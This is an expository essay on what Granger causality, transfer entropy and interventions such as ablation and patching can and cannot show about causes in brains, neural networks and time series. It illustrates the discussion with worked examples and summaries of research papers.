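Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, had made a similar defence against an earlier critic, who complained that the measure doesn't reflect the size of the coefficients in the equations that generate the data. They reply that it is meant to measure the size of a "causal effect", which they define as the reduction in prediction error from taking the interaction into account. Recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts changes the coefficients but not the Granger measure.

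This answers the complaint about coefficients, but "effect" can be misunderstood in the same way as Granger's "cause". Barrett and Barnett discuss a case that resembles the two cells that copy each other. X's past fully determines Y, so the Granger measure from Y to X is zero even if Y drives X. They consider this correct, because Y has no independent influence once X's past is known. But a doctor deciding whether to stimulate Y would need to know how X will respond, which the measure doesn't show.

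### When each region drives the other

Chicharro and Ledberg (2012), in *When Two Become One*, question whether researchers should ask how much one brain region affects another during the brain's natural activity, arguing that this question often has no answer. They separate it from the questions of whether a causal connection exists and how it works. An experiment can show whether a connection exists, for example by injecting current into one neuron to make it fire and watching another. Experiments and models can help explain how the connection works.

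They say that X has a "natural causal effect" on Y if seeing X at some value gives the same probabilities for Y as setting it there:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | do(X = x)) for every x.

If this holds, one can treat each natural value of X as if someone had set it. It holds if X and Y have no common cause and Y does not influence X. But if Y also influences X, the activity of X is partly a response to Y, and one can't simply attribute whatever follows to X.

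A system with two equations shows the difficulty:

X(t) = Y(t−1) + A(t) and Y(t) = 0.5·X(t−1) + B(t),

where A and B are new, independent disturbances with variance 1. The variance of Y is 1.67. How much of it is due to X? One approach is to cut the connection from X to Y, which lowers the variance to 1, a fall of 40%. Another is to leave the connections alone and remove only the disturbances that begin in X. The variance then falls to 1.33, or by 20%. The answers differ because some of what X sends to Y is an echo of Y's own earlier activity. The first method credits X with the echo and the second does not. If Y had no influence on X, both methods would give 20%.

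Vision provides a real example. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small parts of a scene and send signals to an area called MT, whose cells respond to much larger parts. MT sends signals back, which change how the first cells respond to the surroundings of an object. The activity of MT therefore depends on the cells it influences. Chicharro and Ledberg think researchers should ask how the two-way connection produces the joint activity, for instance by comparing that activity when the connection is stronger and weaker. Since most brain regions have such loops, they conclude that describing natural brain activity as the effect of one region on another is of limited use. They would use transfer entropy to test whether a connection exists, if the analysis leaves out no common cause, but not to measure the connection's strength.

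Their argument still allows some measures of strength. A researcher can measure the effect of cutting a connection, as Janzing and colleagues proposed, and that effect is well defined even in a loop. In the example, it is a fall of 40%. But that number applies only to cutting the connection, and a different change would probably give a different number.

For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to many medical questions. A surgeon wants to know whether removing a region will stop the seizures, and a neurologist wants to know what an implanted electrode will do. Both questions are about interventions, so they have answers even if every region involved influences all the others. Recordings can suggest which region to try first, but they don't show directly how the other regions will behave without it.

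## The layers of artificial neural networks

Researchers can read and change any number inside an artificial neural network, just as they can with a simulated chip. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results into a single number, called its activation, and passes that number to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right, but it doesn't show what the individual units do.

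Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from the network's activations. A probe only observes the network, but researchers can also intervene on it through ablation or patching. Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero, and patching replaces it with the activation that the same unit had on another input.

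### Three meanings of "before"

One activation can come before another because it belongs to an earlier layer, an earlier word in a text, or an earlier training step.

The order of the layers can't show which units affect the answer. The network's design places every unit in layer 3 before every unit in layer 4. This order is equally likely whether a given unit determines the answer or has no effect on it, so by Bayes' theorem it leaves the odds unchanged. In a network without loops, the order does rule out influence from layer 4 to layer 3 on the same input.

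Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute activations for every token at every layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) equates next-token prediction with Granger causal inference, because the model learns to forecast each token from those before it. This relation is between the words of a text, so it doesn't show which activations the model uses to make the forecast.

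Training steps form a more familiar kind of time series. Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, trained a model to distinguish pictures of dresses, sneakers and bags. They calculated the transfer entropy between the parts of the model for each class during training, and described the results as "causal dependencies". One part changed before the others. It may have influenced them, or it may have changed first because its pictures were easier to learn. Freezing that part early in training and watching the others would help decide between these explanations.

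### Two copies of one bit

Observation can fail to show which unit affects the output, even in a very small network. In one example, the input is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output copies B. The connection from A to the output has a weight of zero.

| Input | A | B | Output | Output with A set to 0 | Output with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
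| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit predicts the output perfectly, so each gives one bit of information about it. A probe can read the input from either unit with 100% accuracy. Neither unit adds anything to the other:

I(A; output | B) = I(B; output | A) = 0.

Any measure that depends only on the recorded activations must treat A and B alike, because they always have the same value. Partial information decomposition would classify the whole bit as redundant, which is correct but doesn't show which copy the output depends on.

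Ablation and patching both distinguish A from B. In ablation, setting A to 0 does not change the output, while setting B to 0 makes it wrong half of the time. In patching, when the input is 1, replacing B's value with the one it had when the input was 0 changes the output to 0. Doing the same to A has no effect.

In a network this small, one could look at the weights, but they are much harder to interpret in a large network, where an activation can reach the output by a huge number of routes, some of which may cancel each other.

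### How a later layer hides an earlier cause

Suppose instead that the units form a chain. A copies the input, B copies A but makes an error one time in ten, and the output copies B.

| Unit | Information about the output | Information added once the other unit is known | Chance that the output is 1 if someone sets the unit to 1, or to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 90%, or 10% |
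| B | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 100%, or 0% |

Unit A has a strong effect on the output, but it adds nothing to a prediction that already includes B, a unit in a later layer. B screens off A from the output, just as air pressure screens off a barometer from a storm, although the barometer has no effect on the storm. The order of the layers helps with the interpretation, because B comes after A and so can't be a common cause of A and the output.

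If B made no errors, neither unit would improve a prediction made from the other. Most trained networks are like this because they calculate each layer exactly from earlier ones. If no connection skips a layer, a complete record of any one layer determines the output, and no other layer can improve the prediction. If another layer does improve it, the record is incomplete, for example because the researcher has rounded each activation to 0 or 1.

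### What probes can show

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether they could read syntactic categories, sentence length and many other properties from a layer's activations, and they often could. But researchers can't tell from a probe's success whether they have found a unit like A or a unit like B.

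Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test by intervention: they removed a property from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured how this affected its word predictions. If the model relies on knowing which words are nouns and which are verbs, for example, its predictions should get worse without that information. They found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model's task depended on it.

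Later reviews have been similarly cautious. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has a section headed "Probes detect correlations, rather than causal variables, in hidden activations". The result about BERT is trustworthy only to the extent that the intervention removed the property completely and changed nothing else, which later work has questioned.

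### Does information flow predict the effect of pruning?

A more careful measure of information might be more reliable than probes at identifying the parts that matter. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested this on small networks in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* They hoped eventually to find targets for treatment in the brain, where doctors can't try every possible intervention.

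They gave the networks a problem with a wanted and an unwanted kind of information. A network had to predict a label, such as whether a person has a high income, and in doing so it could pick up a bias related to a protected attribute, such as the person's sex. For each unit V, they defined the flow of information about a message M as

flow(V) = the largest value of I(M; V | S),

where S can be any set of units in the same layer. Choosing the largest value ensures that the measure counts synergy, as with the two switches on a staircase. They then multiplied a unit's flow by the size of the weight on each outgoing connection.

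In the network with two copies, A and B each have a flow of one bit, but A's connection to the output has a flow of zero because its weight is zero. The measure gives the right answer here only because it includes the connection's weight, so it is not purely observational.

The first experiment used artificial data and 100 networks, each with three hidden units (the units between input and output) and different starting weights. Venkatesh and colleagues pruned one connection at a time by setting its weight to zero. Pruning connections with a larger flow of information about the protected attribute tended to reduce bias more, and pruning those with a larger flow about the label tended to reduce accuracy more. The relation was weak, and a straight line explained only a small part of the variation.

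They also weakened the connections that carried the most information about the protected attribute relative to the label. On average, this reduced the bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. Results were similar for networks trained on US census records that had been altered to add a bias.

The measure worked less well in a larger network that recognised handwritten digits. Pruning groups of connections still produced similar trade-offs, but the flow through a single connection was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. This network had only 30 hidden units, far fewer than any modern language model has, so the result doesn't suggest that the method would work for single connections in much larger networks.

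Venkatesh and colleagues also explain why no guarantee is possible. A unit can carry a lot of information that later units don't use, as A does. Conversely, a unit W can carry no information about M but act as a gate. The next unit passes M on when W is 0 and stays at 0 when W is strongly negative. Removing W then changes how the output depends on M, although the flow of information about M through W is zero.

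### Transfer entropy between layers

Some researchers have used transfer entropy for a similar purpose. In *Transfer Entropy in Deep Neural Networks*, Andonie, Caţaron and Moldovan (2025) write that it can reveal "the causal information flow" between neurons or layers, but also that it is "not a general measure of causality". The details of their calculation show that the second description is better.

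They record the activations of two connected units in neighbouring layers while the network processes training images one after another. They set each activation to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, which gives a series J for the unit in the earlier layer and a series I for the unit in the later layer. They then calculate the transfer entropy from J to I, counting each training image as one time step and using only the previous image as the past. Here "before" has a fourth meaning, that one image came earlier in the sequence than another.

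Suppose one image shows a cat and the next a truck. The calculation measures whether J's response to the cat helps predict I's response to the truck. But through the connection between the two units, J's response to the cat affects I's response to the same cat. Both responses belong to the same time step, so the calculation leaves this influence out, just as a Granger test misses an effect within a single period. If the network with two copies receives a random sequence of bits, the transfer entropy from B to the output is zero, although B alone determines the output.

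An estimate from real data won't be exactly zero, because chance alone produces an average of about 1.4/n bits for n images in random order. That is 0.014 bits for 100 images and 0.00014 for 10,000. Andonie and colleagues report that long series from large data sets tend to give values between 0.0001 and 0.000001, which they found too small to be useful. Values this small are roughly what we would expect if the true transfer entropy were close to zero.

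Training can link successive images, because each adjustment of the weights depends on earlier activations. However, the best results for image networks came from series one batch long. A batch is the group of images that a network processes between adjustments, so the weights don't change within such a series.

To speed up training, Andonie and colleagues multiply each weight adjustment by 1 minus the transfer entropy. In a test on photographs of house numbers, their network reached 94% accuracy after 9 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, both networks needed three passes, but theirs took 1,138 seconds instead of 102. Such comparisons can show whether the new training rule is useful, but not that transfer entropy measures causal influence, since random numbers of a similar size might help too. Replacing the transfer entropy with such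 numbers would be a simple experiment.

In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024), the same researchers tracked transfer entropy during training. They found that it fell as accuracy rose, and they interpret the fall as the network discarding irrelevant information. But almost anything that changes steadily during training will be correlated with accuracy, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

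Their *Transfer Entropy in Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) is more cautious. It warns against causal interpretations of transfer entropy and calls the word "causality" by itself a misnomer. It also repeats the mistaken claim that Granger renamed his concept "temporally related". The practice has also spread to language models. Barham's doctoral dissertation, *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (2025), uses the measure to map flows between the components of a transformer.

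An alternative is to intervene on the network, as Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) do in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*. They feed independent random values into a layer and measure how much information about those values reaches the next layer. In the network with two copies, this method would give one bit for B and zero for A. However, random values may put the network into states that no real input produces.

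### Changing one layer at a time

Recent experiments on language models show that the effect of an intervention depends on both the layer and the word. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion weights all 144 versions of a calendar problem (for example, which month comes four months after January). The models answered between 70% and 95% of them correctly.

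The researchers changed "January" into "February" at a given layer by taking the difference between the two words' average activations at that layer and adding it to the activations for "January". They then measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer that would be right for February. The intervention worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, changing the activations of the final token, from which the model produces its answer, was much more effective. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern, as did similar problems about days and clock times.

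A probable explanation is that the final token has already received the information about the starting month by the later layers. Even if a probe could still read "January" from the original word there, the model would make little further use of it. A single probe result is therefore weak evidence of how the model uses a word in general.

The experiment used short problems with a small set of possible answers, so the boundary may be elsewhere for other tasks. The experiment also shows why an ablation at only one layer can mislead. Someone who changed the starting month only in the last few layers might conclude that the model ignores it.

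### When other parts take over

As with the three wires and the majority vote, ablating one part at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose the network with two copies outputs 1 whenever A or B is 1. Setting either A or B to 0 has no effect, because the other still carries the bit, but setting both to 0 keeps the output at 0 whatever the input. Patching a 1 into A when the input is 0 changes the output, but patching a 0 into A when the input is 1 doesn't.

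In this example the backup is always active, but parts of a language model can also change their behavior when another part is removed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found backup attention heads that take over when researchers remove the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for the removal of earlier ones, and called this the Hydra effect. An ablation measures the effect of removing a part after the rest of the network has adjusted, so it can understate how much that part normally contributes.

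Venkatesh and colleagues weakened the connections in their small networks that carried the most information about the label relative to the protected attribute. Accuracy stayed steady at first, but bias increased. Other, more biased connections may have made up for the loss.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) measured how common such alternatives are in Llama 3 models. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and searched for settings that let the model perform a task well, once with slight pressure to keep the gates open and once with slight pressure to close them. A head whose gate stays open despite pressure to close helps with the task, and one whose gate closes despite pressure to stay open interferes with it. A head whose gate follows the pressure both times makes little difference.

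They repeated the procedure ten times from different random starting points. For questions about syntax, around 70% of the heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. The model contained several largely separate sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. The sets overlapped more for mathematical problems, where between 18% and 38% of heads helped in every run. Whether many of the heads matter therefore depends on what the other heads are doing.

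Yavuz found the same thing on a smaller scale by testing all 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons. The questions required two steps, so to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. When Yavuz patched in the activations from a question about only the first step, one model answered "France". Across three small models, the patched model began its answer with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

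Patching all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference between the two answers in 28 cases, but the full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of those cases, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. An experiment can therefore correctly show that removing or patching a group changes an answer without identifying a unique set of neurons responsible for it.

### Activations the network never produces

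Setting an activation to zero can do more than remove it, because zero can be a very unusual value for that activation. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also occurred on new questions. By the usual standards, this was good evidence that the selected neurons helped the model recall capitals.

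Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model depended on this roughly constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular city. Ablating the neurons did have a causal effect, but that effect alone does not show what they represent.

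Observation also can't detect this effect. A constant has zero entropy, so it can't carry information about anything, and any measure of predictive information will be zero for it, however much the network depends on it.

Interventions on a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, are harder still because the property doesn't belong to one unit. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared six intervention methods on BERT. The model had to choose a verb for sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where "locks" is right because "boy" is singular. A good intervention should change the grammatical number of "boy" but not that of "keys".

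The researchers trained separate probes to check this. Completeness measures how fully the intended property changed, and selectivity measures how little the other property changed. They combined the two into a reliability score using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table gives the results for four of the methods in the last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
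|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activations from singular to plural, or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts the activations until a nonlinear probe reads the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes the directions from which simple probes read the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes a small set of such directions, chosen together | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

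Two methods similar to FGSM scored 0.51. No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was the best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, while FGSM and similar methods did better in the first nine.

Deleting the property was much less reliable than reversing it, even though AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because no real sentence corresponds to the deletion. Replacing "boy" with "boys" reverses the number, but English has no version of the noun without number. Deletion may therefore produce activations unlike any the model has processed before. The probes that check the result were not trained on such activations either, so the low completeness scores may partly reflect the probes' errors.

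These results weaken the evidence from amnesic probing, which also removes properties. If the removal is incomplete, the model may still be using the property even when its performance holds up. If the removal changes other properties too, a fall in performance may be due entirely to those changes. Both kinds of error could hide a correlation between what probes can read and what the model uses. But even with perfect measurements, a probe may read a property that the model doesn't use, as the network with two copies shows.

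AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings. This is strong evidence that something AlterRep changed affects the choice, and the subject's grammatical number is the obvious candidate. But its selectivity was only 0.72, so it also changed other things, as the heart drugs did.

### Choosing what to change

Observation can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons one by one, but each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend measuring information flow to choose a few promising targets, then confirming them by experiment.

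In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly each attention head responded at each token while a model solved school mathematics problems. They then used an extension of partial information decomposition to rank the heads from most synergistic to most redundant, based on how each head's activity related to that of the others. The synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Because the ranking used only observations, the researchers tested it by removing heads from another model. Accuracy fell most when they removed the most synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the most redundant heads first.

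The ranking was clearly useful for finding important heads, but synergy may not have been the reason. Other interventions in the same study, such as skipping a whole layer or subtracting its contribution from the input to a later one, also had their largest effects in the middle layers. A ranking that simply favoured those layers might have done nearly as well. Comparing heads within the same layer would help test this.

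Prediction can also be the only goal. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, calculated how closely the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated from token to token. Simple probes used these correlations to predict how well a model would forecast a given text, and explained 85% to 91% of the variation in three small models. Probes that used the neurons' activations explained only 39% to 43%. The researchers then intervened on the most highly connected neurons and concluded that the models use the structure of these correlations. The interventions are stronger evidence that the neurons matter than that the correlations do, because changing a neuron alters much more than its correlations with others.

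A probe can be useful even if the activity it reads has no effect on the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues, for example, also tried their probes as a way to detect when a model is making things up. A detector needs to be accurate on the texts where people use it. To stop the model from making things up, developers would also need to know what happens when they change the activity the probe reads.

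## When timing does support a causal conclusion

Researchers can test what a neural network's activations do by changing them, but people who study economies or ecosystems often have only a record of what happened. If one variable changes before another in that record, the timing can still support a causal conclusion, but only with further assumptions.

### From a forecast to a direct cause

Suppose that the next value of Y depends on earlier values of the recorded series and on some noise:

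Y(t) = f(past of Y, past of Z, past of X, E(t)).

Z stands for all the other recorded series, and E(t) for every influence on Y that the record leaves out. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X's past, while holding the pasts of Y and Z fixed, changes the distribution of Y(t). A Granger test that includes Z agrees with this definition under four conditions:

- The record includes every common cause of X and Y, so E(t) is independent of X's past once one knows the pasts of Y and Z.
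- No series influences another within a single time step.
- The measurements are accurate, and frequent enough to preserve the order of events.
- The pasts of Y and Z don't completely determine X's past.

If X is not a direct cause of Y, the rule f doesn't use X's past. Once the pasts of Y and Z are known, the only remaining uncertainty about Y(t) comes from E(t). X's past gives no information about E(t), so it can't improve the forecast. If X is a direct cause, some change in X's past alters the distribution of Y(t) while everything else stays the same. Unless the other series determine X's past, a long record will contain cases with and without that change, so including X improves the forecast.

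White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, proved a general version of this result. They showed that if the first condition holds, Granger causality is present if and only if a corresponding form of structural causality is present. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects the result to the models of Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation.

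A linear example shows what happens when a condition fails. Suppose that only X's latest value matters. Let b be its direct effect on Y, per unit. Let k be how much higher E(t) tends to be when X was one unit higher and the pasts of Y and Z were the same. Let v be the variance in X that the pasts of Y and Z can't predict. The regression gives X a coefficient of b + k, and including X reduces the error variance by (b + k)² × v. Four earlier examples fit this formula:

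| System | b | k | v | Fall in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps, coin missing | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Furnace, outdoor cold missing | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Furnace, outdoor cold included | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cells that copy each other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One can infer an influence from a positive result only if k is zero and the recording is good. Effects within a time step are less of a problem for this inference. If X acts on Z and Z acts on Y before the next measurement, the test will wrongly suggest a direct link, but X does influence Y.

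Inferring from a negative result that X has no direct influence requires further conditions. A hidden cause must not cancel the effect, as the cold does in the furnace example. X must also vary independently of the other series, and its effect must take at least one time step, unlike the government's effect in Leamer's market. If all four conditions hold, cancellation can't hide a direct link, because the test holds the other routes fixed, though it can still do so in tests that include only some of the series.

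### Using the conditions

The condition about common causes is usually the hardest to meet. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) points out that White and Lu's definition of structural causality implicitly assumes that no relevant variable is missing. But researchers don't always have to measure a common cause directly. In *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, White and Pettenuzzo (2010) explain that a stand-in is enough if X's past gives no further information about E(t) once the stand-in is known. The stand-in can even come later, provided X didn't influence it. For example, a thermometer reading taken an hour later could help researchers estimate the heat that affected both ice-cream sales and crime. An inaccurate stand-in would remove only part of the false link.

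White and Pettenuzzo also note that if b is known to be zero, any Granger relation must come from k, so a positive test reveals a missing common cause. One can read Roll's result about orange juice prices and Florida's weather this way. White and Lu propose tests of this kind to check whether a set of variables is adequate.

As Hendry warned, even a correct value of b may not predict the effect of a new policy rule. In White and Pettenuzzo's model, the equation for the target stays the same under every new rule only if the target doesn't respond to the policy instrument within the same period. They find this assumption plausible because the public often knows little about the policymaker's rule. It is less plausible for share prices, which can move within seconds of a central bank's announcement.

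### Setting one value in a time series

Michael Eichler and Vanessa Didelez, in *On Granger-causality and the effect of interventions in time series* (2010), assume that the Granger relations in a complete system are known and work out what they imply about interventions. An intervention replaces the process that normally produces X at time t, for example by setting X to a fixed value, choosing it at random, or choosing it by a rule based on earlier events.

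This approach requires that the intervention on X at time t not change anything that happened before t, or the other series at t. What happens afterwards must depend on the value of X, not on whether someone set it.

These assumptions give a formula for the effect. Let H be the whole recorded history before t, and let Z now be the values of all the other series at t, including Y. Then

P(Y(t+1) = y | do(X(t) = x)) = Σ P(h) · P(z | h) · P(y | x, z, h), summed over h and z.

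If there are no hidden common causes and no effects within a time step, X(t) and Z are independent given the history. One can therefore replace P(z | h) with P(z | x, h) and sum over z, which leaves

P(Y(t+1) = y | do(X(t) = x)) = Σ P(Y(t+1) = y | X(t) = x, H = h) · P(H = h), summed over h.

This is the adjustment formula from the first section, with the history in place of the patient's sex. It also works for later values of Y. The record must contain cases in which X takes the value x after each kind of history, so the formula doesn't work for a perfect thermostat, which always responds to the same history in the same way.

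Analysts rarely need the whole history, and Eichler and Didelez give rules for using a causal diagram to tell whether a smaller set of series is enough. They also cover sequences of interventions, which matter because changing X once can have a different effect from keeping it changed.

### Fertiliser, weeds and a crop

Suppose that a farmer records fertiliser X, weeds Z and crop growth Y every week, each as a deviation from its average:

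X(t) = 0.5·Z(t−1) + A(t),

Z(t) = 0.5·Z(t−1) + 0.5·X(t−1) + B(t),

Y(t) = X(t−2) − Z(t−1) + C(t),

where A, B and C are independent noise with variance 1. The fertiliser feeds the crop after two weeks, but it feeds the weeds after one, and the weeds slow the crop a week later. The farmer also spreads more fertiliser when there were more weeds the week before.

One more unit of fertiliser directly increases growth two weeks later by one unit. It also adds half a unit of weeds, which reduces growth by half a unit, so the total effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Identification and estimation of structural vector autoregressive models via LU decomposition* (2025) gives the general rule that, in a linear system, the total effect is the direct effect plus the products of the direct effects along each indirect route.

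The coefficient on fertiliser depends on what else the farmer includes in the regression:

| Included with this week's fertiliser | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | Neither effect |
| Weeds one week before | 0.5 | Total effect |
| Weeds one week after | 1 | Direct effect |

The first coefficient is too low because earlier weeds lead the farmer to spread more fertiliser and also persist long enough to slow the crop. The adjustment formula removes this distortion by including the weeds measured before the fertiliser is spread. Including weeds measured afterwards removes some of the effect that the farmer wants to measure. A Granger test includes these later weeds because it uses the latest value of every series, so its coefficient of 1 correctly measures the direct effect but overstates the benefit of spreading more fertiliser.

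If the farmer permanently increases the fertiliser by one unit a week, the weeds eventually increase by one unit too, and the crop gains nothing. The direct effect is therefore 1, the effect of a single change is 0.5, and the effect of a lasting change is 0. All three are correct, but only the last would help the farmer choose a permanent weekly amount.

### Algorithms that allow for hidden causes

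Testing every series against the entire history of every other takes a lot of data. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, describes how an algorithm called PCMCI reduces the number of variables. For each series, PCMCI first shortlists earlier values that might be direct causes, dropping any whose association with the series disappears once the algorithm allows for others on the list. It then tests each possible link while allowing for the shortlists of both the effect and the cause. Including the cause's shortlist prevents a slow-moving series from looking influential merely because it resembles its own past.

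PCMCI assumes that no common cause is missing. A related algorithm, LPCMCI, drops this assumption and can mark two series as sharing a hidden cause. It can't do this from the two series alone, but other series can help. Suppose that A influences X, B influences Y, and X and Y are correlated. If X influenced Y, A should be associated with Y. If A is unrelated to Y, and B is unrelated to X, the remaining explanation is a hidden common cause. Leamer's idea of using the weatherman's health works in the same way.

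This reasoning depends on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. If A also affected Y by another route that cancelled its effect through X, the algorithm's output would wrongly show no influence from X. This output is also less informative than an ordinary causal diagram. It may show that a hidden cause exists, but not what it is, and researchers often can't calculate the effect of an intervention from it.

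Allowing for hidden causes doesn't guarantee better results. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on several data sets. A method scores 1 if it ranks every real link above every absent one, and about 0.5 if it guesses. On simulated linear data with a hidden common cause, the ordinary Granger test scored 0.67 and LPCMCI, which allows for hidden causes, scored 0.75. On German river data from which the researchers had removed a common upstream source, they scored 0.51 and 0.57. eSRU, a neural network method that doesn't allow for hidden causes, scored 0.94 and 0.86 on the same two data sets.

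Measured common causes can also mislead if the analyst assumes the wrong form for their effects. Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*, use machine learning to remove the effects of measured common causes, whatever their shape, before looking for links. In their simulation, 4.7% of the links found by their method were false, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary vector autoregression. PCMCI had a similar rate, 4.5%, but the new method was better at finding how many lags mattered. These figures do not apply to unmeasured common causes.

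### Convergent cross mapping

Some systems have little or no randomness, and there the fourth condition can fail completely. Butler and colleagues give this example, in which X influences Y but Y has no influence on X:

X(t) = 3.9·X(t−1)·(1 − X(t−1)),

Y(t) = 3.7·Y(t−1)·(1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2·X(t−1)).

Rearranging the second equation gives X(t−1) in terms of Y(t) and Y(t−1). If Y is 0.2 and then 0.5328, X must have been 0.4 at the start. The first equation then gives the next X, 0.936, and the second gives the next Y, about 0.552. Two successive values of Y are therefore enough to predict the next one exactly, so X can't improve the forecast, even though changing X would change Y.

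Butler and colleagues write that a Granger test would wrongly find that Y influences X, because Y's past predicts X. A linear test might make this mistake, but a test with exact forecasts couldn't, because X's last value already predicts X perfectly. That test would find no influence in either direction.

Convergent cross mapping, which the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, uses the traces that a cause leaves in its effect. To test whether sea temperature influences sardine numbers, a researcher tries to reconstruct the temperature from the sardine record. The researcher finds earlier periods when sardine numbers followed a similar pattern, averages the temperatures at those times, and compares the result with the real temperature. If the match improves as the record gets longer and then levels off, this is evidence that temperature influences sardines. This reverses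 Granger's approach, because the researcher uses the effect to estimate the cause.

The mathematics behind the method applies to deterministic systems that settle into a bounded pattern, and it requires enough past values to reconstruct the system's state. Butler and colleagues warn that noise and randomness can spoil the results. If X controls Y very strongly, the method may find influence in both directions. The mathematics doesn't formally assume that the record includes every common cause, but in practice a strong hidden one can still produce false links.

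The two lamps violate the method's assumptions because the coin is random. Someone who applied the method anyway could reconstruct Y from the last two values of X and would conclude that Y influences X. A Granger test gives the opposite direction, and both conclusions are wrong.

### Combining Granger tests with graphs and interventions

Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, accepts a link between two series only if they are associated both on their own and after controlling for all the other series. Controlling for the other series removes false links due to measured common causes. Testing the pair alone guards against associations that arise only from controlling for a shared effect. But this rule would also reject both staircase switches as causes of the light, because neither is associated with the light unless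 one knows the other's position.

Adedayo's method assumes that the data include every common cause, and its test results varied greatly. On one of Adedayo's simulations, it found all the real links, while another method, NTS-NOTEARS, found 3% of them. On data used to test NTS-NOTEARS, Adedayo's method reported 54% of the absent links as real, while NTS-NOTEARS reported none. A good score on simulated data may therefore mainly reflect how well the simulation suits the method.

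*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) uses a model that predicts the next event to look for causes in vehicle fault logs with about 29,000 types of event. It says that large next-token models are "for free, a causal discovery engine" and proves that better prediction reduces the error in finding causes. But the proof assumes that the log records every common cause. If an unrecorded worn part triggers one fault code immediately and another a day later, the method will mistake the first code for a cause of the second, as a Granger test does with the two lamps.

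Zhang and colleagues' method, GRACE, can reveal this mistake by comparing records from several environments, such as sales in different regions. A promotion in one region might change how strongly the sales of one product affect those of another. If a hidden cause works the same way everywhere, it can't explain a difference between regions. The researchers don't need to know where the promotion took place or which link it changed.

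For linear systems, GRACE provably identifies the regions where a link changed if the link changed in at least one region but fewer than half of them, and if the change is large enough. In a simulation with five environments, a link had a normal strength of 0.5. GRACE estimated this strength as 0.49 when the link was weaker in one environment and 0.36 when it was weaker in two. When it was weaker in three, the estimate fell to 0.07 because most environments then had the weaker link.

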